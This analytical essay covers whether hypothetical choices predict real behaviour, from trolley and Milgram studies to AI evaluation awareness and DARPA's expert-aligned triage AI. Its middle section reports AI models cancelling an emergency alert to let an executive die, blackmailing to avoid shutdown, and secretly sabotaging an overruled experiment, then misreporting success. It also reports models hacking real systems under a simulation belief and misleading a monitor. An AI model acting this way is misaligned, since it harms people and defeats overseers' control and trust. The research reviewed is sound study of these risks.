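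Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas match what they do. They brought 192 students at Ghent University, one at a time, into a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

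Of the students who read the description, 34 percent said they would leave the button alone, but only 16 percent of those in the room did so. Both groups had rated ten written dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save several, on a five-point scale. Among the students who read about the mice, each extra point in favour of the sacrifice multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. Among those in the room, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, which was not significantly different from no effect.

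Among the students who pressed the button, those who had favoured sacrifice in their written answers pressed it sooner. Students who had favoured sacrifice also generally felt less doubt and discomfort about their choice. An examiner who used the questionnaire would have learned more about how the students would feel than about what they would do.

Other psychologists published four commentaries on the experiment, and Bostyn and Roets replied to all of them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). The most damaging criticism came from Evans and Brandt, who pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. They tested the difference between 2.14 and 1.35 directly, and it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this, but replied that the study had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference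 of this kind. They also argued that the group in the room was large enough to reveal a link as strong as the one on paper, if one existed.

The published figures aren't quite enough to settle that. A rough calculation from them gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the effect in the room, which includes 2.14. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that more people press the button when the mice are in front of them, but weak evidence that written answers don't predict who will.

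Plunkett and Greene subtracted each student's rating of one option from their rating of the other, and found a borderline link between this score and behaviour in the room. Bostyn and Roets objected that this method assumes the two ratings vary equally, but the ratings did not. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems are meant to show how people think, not to predict how individuals will differ. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) likewise defended hypothetical dilemmas, partly because people judge one another's moral choices even if they never face such a choice themselves. These are fair defences of the research, but they don't help an examiner who wants to know what a particular candidate will do.

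The students also may not have believed in the shocks. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that no mouse would be hurt, they answered 55 percent on average. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cited their own earlier experiments on real-life trolley problems and criticised the deception, partly because it could have made the students suspicious. Bostyn and Roets replied that suspicion depends on how believable a set-up is, and that students would have been just as suspicious if the shocks had been real. Only 12 students had been certain that nothing would happen, most were very uncomfortable, and removing the sceptics didn't change the results. Still, someone who thinks the shock is probably fake is not making quite the same choice as someone who is sure it's real.

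### Money against pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, used a human victim and gave participants a selfish reason to do harm. Twenty participants in Cambridge each received £20 and could spend up to £1 per round, over 20 rounds, to protect another volunteer from an electric shock. Paying the full pound prevented the shock, and paying nothing resulted in the strongest one. At the end, participants could multiply the money they had kept by up to ten. The supposed volunteer was working with the researchers, and the video of his hand jerking had been recorded during real shocks in an earlier session.

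Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do. They said they would keep an average of £1.53 of the £20, and only 7 percent said they would keep anything. The participants with real money kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept some. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 88 other people to predict the difference, and 74 percent expected people to do less harm when the choice was real.

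Participants who doubted that the shocks were real would have had no reason to pay, so disbelief could explain the whole result. The researchers had let each participant meet the other volunteer and feel a mild shock, and they excluded four people who expressed serious doubts. The 15 participants who believed most firmly in the shocks still kept £11.75. This check relies on what people said afterwards, but the gap is too wide for a few hidden sceptics to explain.

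The short description also asked for one decision instead of twenty, and readers never met the other volunteer. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore added detail to the imaginary version in steps. In the fullest version, 15 participants met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that both the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much of the imaginary money as other participants kept of the real money.

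That is encouraging, because it suggests that a detailed simulation can bring out choices that a written question misses. But the groups were small, and if the amounts varied about as much in both, the true averages could differ by around £3 in either direction. The people in the fullest version also had little reason to impress anyone, while a candidate in a licensing test has a career at stake and may choose whatever she thinks the examiner wants to see.

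In both experiments, people did more harm than the written answers suggested, but for opposite reasons. The Ghent students hurt one mouse to spare five, and the Cambridge participants let a stranger suffer for money. An examiner therefore can't correct written answers by assuming that people are worse, or better, than they claim.

### Did Milgram's participants believe him?

Milgram's (1963) experiment, the most famous on how people act when they think they are hurting somebody, has the same weakness. Milgram recruited 40 men for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale University. An experimenter told each man to give another volunteer, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to increase the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65 percent) went to the maximum of 450.

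The popular conclusion that most of us would torture a stranger if someone in authority told us to depends on the men having believed that they were hurting the learner. If they guessed that the learner was safe, they were only obeying a harmless instruction.

Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared how strongly participants believed the shocks were real with how far they went, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) revisited it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* and found that in 18 of the 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than the rest. According to Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, the reanalysis covered 656 questionnaires. Across the experiments, 56 percent of participants refused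 to continue at some point, and Gina Perry said that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse.

In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject the idea that participants in Milgram's experiments obeyed because they didn't believe the shocks were real. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they argue that participants overwhelmingly reported believing in the shocks, that those who obeyed and those who disobeyed reported very similar levels of belief, and that people who had realized the shocks were fake would hardly have been so distressed. They also count 20 replications around the world, some with quite different set-ups.

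Milgram put the share of participants who believed the shocks were real at 75 percent, while Perry puts it at about half, as Gizmodo reports. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count participants who thought the shocks were probably real as believers.

A bigger problem is that Milgram asked participants what they had believed after he had told them that nobody was hurt. By then, men who had gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to remember doubting the shocks, and men who had refused had a strong reason to remember being convinced. We can't tell from the questionnaires whether disbelief led people to obey or whether they claimed it afterwards because they had obeyed.

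Even if Perry's figures are right, they suggest that many full believers still obeyed. Suppose that half the participants were full believers. If "two and a half times" refers to the odds of refusing, about 67 percent of believers refused and 45 percent of the others did. If it refers to the share who refused, the figures are 80 and 32 percent. So between a fifth and a third of the people who were convinced they were hurting a man would have carried on to the end.

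The reanalysis does weaken the case for using 65 percent as an estimate of how many people would knowingly do this. That figure comes from one of 23 variations, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry describe striking differences in obedience between them in *Meta-Milgram*. It also mixes people who thought they were torturing someone with people who trusted Yale not to let them. In an openly simulated test, everyone belongs to the second group. A trainee medic who abandons a mannequin knows that nobody will be hurt, so her choice is weak evidence of whether she could walk past a person begging for help.

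### The price of not telling people

Covert testing, in which people don't know they are being tested, is the most direct way to find out whether someone who can do the job actually does it. It works best for common situations that an actor can imitate. An actor can describe chest pain to a general practitioner but can't produce the heart tracing of a heart attack, and nobody can safely test a pilot by secretly disabling an airliner's engine with passengers on board.

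Covert tests are also too expensive to run in large numbers. Ten unannounced visits without a fatal error are compatible with a fatal-error rate of up to 26 percent. The test stops being covert if the doctor spots the actor, so researchers have to ask afterwards whether that happened.

Doctors can agree in advance to visits from actors posing as patients at some point in the next few months, which makes the deception easier to defend. But those who agree may be more confident than those who refuse, and they may take more care with everyone while the study lasts, which would benefit their patients but distort the measurement. A regulator could include the reluctant doctors by making the visits a condition of keeping a licence, but then their consent would not be very free.

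The test can also harm people who aren't part of it. An actor posing as a patient at a doctor's surgery takes an appointment from someone who is ill. A fake motorway crash, staged without telling the ambulance crews, could keep them from a real one.

Deception can also hurt the person being tested. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, discusses a repetition of the experiment on some 200 people at La Trobe University in Australia in 1973 and 1974. Some were reportedly still traumatised decades later. Bostyn and colleagues told their students the truth immediately after the 20 seconds, let them leave at any time with full credit, and chose mice because they couldn't ethically use people. To find out how a medic chooses when she believes that two people are dying and she can save only one, an examiner would have to make her believe it, and she might then spend years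 thinking about the person she left.

Employers can often learn about ordinary work without lying to anyone, as the supermarket did with its checkout records. Airlines can study data from routine flights, and an ambulance service can review which category each medic gave each casualty and what happened next. Staff know these records exist but are unlikely to think about them all day. Records allow a less fair comparison between medics than tests with actors, who present the same case to everyone. A medic who works near a motorway will see worse injuries than one who works near a school.

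## AI models that suspect a test, or mistake reality for one

An AI company can test a language model covertly by leaving out any mention of a test. The model may still detect the test from details that are rare in real use, such as multiple-choice questions or messages from fictional companies. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that suspects a test could distort the result in either direction. The model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of tests to cheat.

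Li and colleagues also distinguish a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is in one. A model may answer correctly when asked whether a conversation is a test, yet never consider the question while sorting casualties.

### What models write, and what they leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in such tests, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

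These counts are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to do this. It leaves a marker in its output when it recognises a test, but its training keeps any mention of the test out of its written reasoning.

Another method is to ask models whether a transcript came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and the transcript's score was the share of that model's answers that pointed to a test. The usual summary of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives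 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors.

Models may tell tests from real use partly by recognizing style. All the models that Li and colleagues compared judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The researchers partly corrected for this. Their test transcripts also contained many short questions and answers, while their real ones contained more coding sessions, so a model could have done fairly well by recognizing the type of task.

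Researchers can also look inside a model if its developer has released it for anyone to run. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts from a study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the 16 differences to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. In all six models they studied, the score at the best layer separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

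The same models hardly ever mentioned a test. At most 6.1 percent of any model's answers showed even a weak sign of suspicion, and the correlation between the internal score and the written signs never exceeded 0.19. That low correlation is less informative than it looks, because nearly every answer showed no suspicion, which left the internal score little to predict. Still, it means an examiner can't conclude that a model hasn't noticed a test just because its answers don't mention one.

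To find out whether recognizing a test affects what a model does, researchers have to vary that recognition and observe the model's response. They can make a scenario more or less realistic, or "steer" the model by adjusting its activations. In one example from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model that had refused a harmful request complied after the researchers steered it towards awareness of a test. In another, a model complied after they steered it away from that awareness.

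Examiners could try to remove whatever gives the test away. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain how they had recognised a test. Format and obviously artificial details made up over 90 percent of the reasons given by the smallest models, and about 60 percent of those given by the larger ones. Most of the larger models' other reasons came from remembering published tests or working out what the prompt was for. When the researchers rewrote 200 suspicious prompts, the models changed their verdict to "real use" in about 48 percent of cases, and in about 71 percent when the researchers also steered them. But a model that calls a prompt real may still not act as it would in real use. In the triage test, an examiner could rewrite every description in a medic's hurried style, but a capable model might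 still notice that the casualties keep arriving one at a time without end.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether an advanced model behaved as its developer intended, because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### The trapped executive

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented office scenarios where each model read a company's emails and could act on them without approval. In the most extreme scenario, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, which set off an automatic alert to the emergency services. The model could cancel such alerts, but it had been told to do so only for false alarms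 and that cancelling one might endanger people in the building.

Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert and left the executive to die in 94 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in about 0 percent. Seven of the ten models in the published results did so in more than half their runs.

Those ten exclude any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1 percent of runs of a control version, where it had no reason to want the executive dead. Anthropic assumed that such models had misunderstood the scenario. The control is good evidence that the remaining ten cancelled the alert because of their conflict with the executive, but it can't show whether they believed he was a real person.

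Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived", and the 94 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a model in charge of emergency calls would let someone die. The company wanted to know whether models had any limits they wouldn't cross when they had a motive, and in this scenario, most models in 2025 did not.

In a more plausible scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic had written the emails to suggest that honest objections would fail, so that blackmail would look like the only way to avoid being shut down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 was told to decide, before doing anything, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use.

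| What Claude Opus 4 wrote | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| This is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

Nobody randomly assigned the model's beliefs about whether it was in a test, so the comparison doesn't establish that believing it was in a test kept it from blackmailing the executive. In some runs, for instance, the model may have taken the threat to itself more seriously from the start, which could have led it both to call the situation real and to blackmail him. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

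The overall blackmail rate is better evidence. Even if Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive in every run where it didn't say whether it thought the scenario was real, the rate with the notice would have been about 30 percent. Without the notice, it was 86 or 96 percent in the two main versions of the scenario. Anthropic decided when to add the notice, so the notice probably caused much of the drop. It may have made the model suspect a test, or just made it stop and think. Anthropic suggests that without such a prompt, models may assume that a situation is real.

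### The search for failures in newer models

After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other kinds of failure in newer models (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, although it refused to rewrite the board minutes. In other simulations, models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, or coached employees to disclose confidential information.

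The clearest case of sabotage took place in a fictional AI laboratory, where each model acted as a research assistant that had objected to an experiment and been overruled by the project leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced an essential file with zeros so that the experiment would run normally but do nothing. It then reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered openly.

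Lynch and colleagues are cautious about these frequencies because they searched for scenarios that produce interesting failures, and adjusted this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might have failed more often in a version of the scenario that nobody found. Another AI model classified the transcripts, and the published margins of error don't include its mistakes. The researchers write that twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but aren't enough to rank models. By the same calculation as for the trainee medic with 20 simulated casualties, a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a sabotage rate of up to 14 percent.

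Raw failure rates are even less meaningful when researchers had to alter the scenarios to get any failures. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 scenarios for *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study. Some scenarios were adapted from Anthropic's 2025 experiments. The first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers altered them until they produced some.

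If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, almost any further change might reduce the misbehaviour, because they have tuned the details to work together. So if the scenario includes a threat to shut the model down, and misbehaviour drops when they remove the threat, that is only weak evidence of self-preservation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, and studied how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. A stated goal, a conflict over goals, and instructions about independence or about avoiding misconduct had the largest effects. Whether the scenario implied that a person would review the model's actions was not among them, which is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well only under supervision should have reacted strongly to it.

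### Real organisations on the other end

Examiners of AI models mostly worry that a model will recognise a test. In 2026 several models made the more dangerous mistake of taking reality for a test. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model has to break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. In four incidents, involving four different Claude models, they broke into the systems of real organisations.

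Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 copied and altered a real company's user records. All the models kept to the task of finding the hidden information, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did.

It would be neat if all four had mistaken reality for a simulation, but their written reasoning shows that only two did.

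| Model | How its reasoning described the targets |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise, never described as simulated |

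Anthropic first said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation as too generous after a closer investigation. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. It usually explained such evidence away, for instance by treating the security companies that installed its software as scripted characters.

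The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of replays. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet made it drop that plan every time, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

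Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the incident and interrupted it to ask about harm, the model admitted in 13 percent of its answers that real harm was possible, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also found hints of unstated doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers its methods for reading that activity too unreliable to settle the matter. The defence that someone believed it was a test is therefore weaker than it sounds, both for a model and for the people who told Milgram's researchers afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real.

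The internal research model ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and later stopped when it recognised a company's name. It may have stopped by luck, because it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point. Claude Opus 4.7 already said that its target was real, so convincing it of that would not have helped. It was wrong about whether it had permission to access the site. In replays, it accessed the real site about 69 percent of the time, 23 percent if the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and never if the operator told it that access was forbidden.

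A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead whoever is checking it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the accompanying reasoning, in which the model claimed everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

### Rebuilding the incident as a test

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, deceived a person, planted harmful software or broke into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, the rate of severe harm was 82 percent for Mythos 5, 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

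In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The two newer models did severe harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and, when they did reach it, were less likely to do harm.

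Anthropic points out that this environment really was a simulation, so the models that said so were right. A model that attacks a fake company might spare a real one, but the incidents show that nobody should count on that, because models can't reliably tell simulations from reality. Anthropic notes that much of its training takes place in simulated environments, which may make models more likely to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

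The percentages also depend on the set-up. Another AI model ran the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create similar conditions. The gap between 82 percent and the low thirties suggests a real improvement, at least in this scenario, but the difference between 31 and 33 percent is too small to mean anything.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits, but it has since added such exercises. As with the nursery bus, the tests had left out a kind of case, though here the missing case depended partly on what the model would believe. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models,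 access to the transcripts for a separate inquiry.

### Does suspicion change what a model does?

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it wrote that it was in a test, while Mythos 5 behaved worst when it wrote that its surroundings were fake. Both patterns make sense if the models suspected different things. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks an email about an affair is a trap set to examine its character, but it may see no harm in attacking a company's computers if it thinks they are practice targets. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that different kinds of suspicion go with different behaviour, and links compliance with harmful requests to reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of abilities. On this view, it makes little sense to report a single rate of suspicion or try to lower it.

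There is also evidence that a model's stated suspicion hardly affects its answers. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed remarks about being in a test in the reasoning of several openly available models. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, this had at most small effects on the models' answers. Because the researchers controlled the remarks, their experiment avoids the main weakness of the blackmail comparison.

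Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage fits the same pattern, but only very weakly. In the laboratory scenario, it wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from around 50 points higher to 35 points lower when the model suspected a test. Lynch and colleagues also find it striking that the only model to secretly sabotage the experiment repeatedly was the one that most often suspected a test. They can't rule out that recognizing the test led to both the suspicion and the sabotage.

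In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on varying amounts of harmful medical or financial advice and measured how far their answers to other questions shifted. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than the others. They should have shifted least if the models had been behaving better in obvious tests, although Kaplan doesn't rule out some effect.

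Schoen and colleagues did find an effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites their work, in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a model acted covertly. Differences in models and tasks may explain the conflicting results. Suspicion has less room to affect the answer to a short question than a long task with tools and a chance to hide something, and some models may change their behavior more than others depending on whether they think a situation is real.

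Deleting a sentence about a test also doesn't stop the model from recognizing the test, because the prompt still contains every clue that made it suspicious. Knecht and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the written remark has little effect on the models they tested, but much weaker evidence that those models would behave the same if nothing gave the test away.

### How far a result could be off

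Suppose, using invented numbers, that the triage assistant suspects a test in 80 percent of simulated cases and wrongly suspects one in 20 percent of real cases. Suppose also that its fatal-error rate depends only on whether it suspects a test.

| | Errors when it suspects a test | Errors when it doesn't | Rate in the test | Rate at real accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful in a suspected test | 1% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
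| More careless in a suspected test | 6% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

In the first row, the test rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2% and the real rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%, so the ambulance service would badly underestimate the danger. In the second row, the service would overestimate the danger and might reject an assistant that was safer in real use than in the test.

The careless assistant is still dangerous. It errs in 2 percent of real accidents, and 1.2 of those 2 percentage points come from accidents it mistakes for tests, so this mistake would account for more than half of the deaths it causes.

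The service also shouldn't remove all suspicion from the test, even if it could. The careless assistant would then show an error rate of 1 percent, half its true rate, because the test would no longer include the suspicion that causes most of its real mistakes. The service needs the assistant to suspect a test about as often in the simulation as on the road, and could replay real conversations to help achieve this. It should also include some deliberately ambiguous cases, and count it as a failure if the assistant takes less care over a casualty who might not exist.

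## Scoring decisions on which experts disagree

The ambulance service can mark most triage cases against an answer key. If the assistant tells a medic to splint a wrist before she stops an arterial bleed, every expert will call it an error. But *ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for comparing AI decision-makers, gives an example with two patients, a thief and the person who tried to stop him. The baseline AI treated the thief first because his injuries were more serious, though an experienced medic might still put the other patient first.

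Examiners could leave out cases on which experts disagree, but then they would never test some of the hardest decisions. They could instead let experts vote on the answer, but if 11 of 20 would treat a thief before another patient, an assistant would lose the mark for agreeing with the other nine. In a nuclear crisis, experts may disagree about whether a threat would prevent a war or start one, and nobody can look up the right answer.

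### Judging an AI by the range of experts

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to build and test AI systems for decisions like these. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, calls a decision difficult if it has no right answer, trusted experts would choose differently, and the decision-maker is short of time, unsure of the facts and torn between conflicting values. Turek argues that ordinary AI tests can't handle such decisions because they require people to agree on the right answers first. He says fixed rules about risk won't work either, because combat changes quickly and commanders want different things in different situations.

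DARPA's programme borrowed its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ or a tumour ends. To test software that outlines these structures, researchers compare its outlines with those of many radiologists. If the software's outlines fall within the radiologists' range over many trials, the researchers call it comparable to a human expert. DARPA planned to do the same with triage, by collecting the decisions of trusted medics and checking where an AI system's decisions fall among them.

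The comparison with imaging is limited because a tumour has a real edge, which a surgeon may later find. Radiologists who disagree about that edge are making different errors about the same fact, but no later examination will show whether the medic should have treated the thief first. An AI whose decisions fall within the experts' range decides as some expert would, but the experts may all be wrong.

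The range also depends on whom the researchers ask. If 1 medic in 20 would make a certain choice, a random panel of 20 medics has a 36 percent chance of including none who would. An AI that made this choice would then fall outside the range, even though some medics agree with it.

### Matching an AI to a medic

The programme describes each medic by a few attributes, meaning priorities that affect her decisions. An early set of scenarios used six, including fairness and risk aversion. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report later results with four:

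| Attribute | What a medic with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Rank patients by how far they are to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Favour patients with closer ties to her own military unit |
| Personal safety | Protect herself when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the ones she has found |

To measure these attributes, researchers give the medic written scenarios and ask what she would do. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes the early scenarios. Each has several possible answers, which the researchers label as showing a high or low level of an attribute. In a simplified version, a medic who favours the less blameworthy patient in eight cases out of ten would get a merit score of 0.8.

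The next step is to make an AI system decide as the medic would. The software company Kitware built such systems for the programme and describes its method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects the attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's score. Suppose the model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.1 for merit and "treat the other patient first" at 0.9. For a medic with a score of 0.8, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the system treats the other patient first. For a medic with a score of 0.2, it treats the thief first.

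This formula can exaggerate a medic's preferences. A medic with a score of 0.6 favours the less blameworthy patient only slightly more often than not. But if every case had options rated 0.1 and 0.9, her AI would favour that patient every time, because 0.6 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. Scenarios with more varied options would reduce the problem.

Finally, the researchers measure trust, which Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system. In the experiment by McVay and colleagues, medics reviewed the decisions of three AI systems. One used a profile close to the medic's own, another used a profile far from it, and the third was a baseline with no profile. The medics rated how much they trusted each system and chose which one they would delegate to.

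### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division and analysed the results of 64. Most of the 75 were combat medics, and the rest included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants.

The medics trusted systems more when the systems' decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. When medics had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's target for its second phase is also 85 percent, up from 60 percent.

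The preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis covered 256 choices, four from each medic, and one medic's choices probably resemble one another. Even if the 256 counted as only 64 independent choices, the true share would still be between about 74 and 92 percent.

The correlation of 0.22 looks much less impressive, because squaring it gives about 0.05, which means alignment accounts for around 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because people differ in how much they trust any AI system. Suppose half the medics rate the baseline 1 out of 5 and the aligned system 2, while the other half rate them 4 and 5. Every medic prefers the aligned system, so it wins 100 percent of the forced choices. But alignment accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in ratings, and the rest comes from the difference between the two halves.

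In this example, half the medics don't really trust either system. A forced choice doesn't record this because it has no option for "neither" or "I'd rather decide myself". From the 85 percent, a commander can learn which of two systems medics would prefer, but not how many would hand over a patient to it. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional as a control, which would have shown how the systems compare with a colleague. McVay and colleagues report results only for the AI systems.

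They also checked whether the written scenarios predict what people do in virtual reality, where medics can move around and treat casualties in any order. They report that the profiles predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and how medics tagged patients, among other things, but they don't say how strong these effects were. This matters because a profile could be a statistically significant predictor and still be wrong about most individual decisions. Virtual reality also can't put the medic in danger, so her personal safety score may say little about what she would do under fire. (The experiments with mice and electric shocks raised the same doubt about hypothetical choices.)

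### Trust given and trust deserved

The experiment measured how much medics trust an AI, which is separate from whether the AI deserves that trust. Most people think their own decisions are sensible, so they will tend to approve of a system that makes the same ones. A medic with a mistaken belief about chest wounds may trust an AI more because it makes the same mistake.

An earlier pilot study for the programme supports this worry. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them decisions by an invented AI that either agreed or disagreed with their own. Although the participants couldn't tell good triage from bad, they trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.15 in one group and 0.22 in the other,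 nearly as strong as among military medics.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations increase trust. They suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, but none of the relevant differences was significant, and the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

An AI that copies one expert also copies that expert's faults. The clearest case is affiliation focus, the tendency to favour patients from one's own side, because some of these choices are already settled by law for military medics. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded receive treatment. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy breaks that rule, whatever his profile. An AI that matched him perfectly would break it too, and he would probably trust it. Researchers can avoid this conflict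 by giving the patients equally serious injuries, so that only choices that medical urgency doesn't decide count towards the profile.

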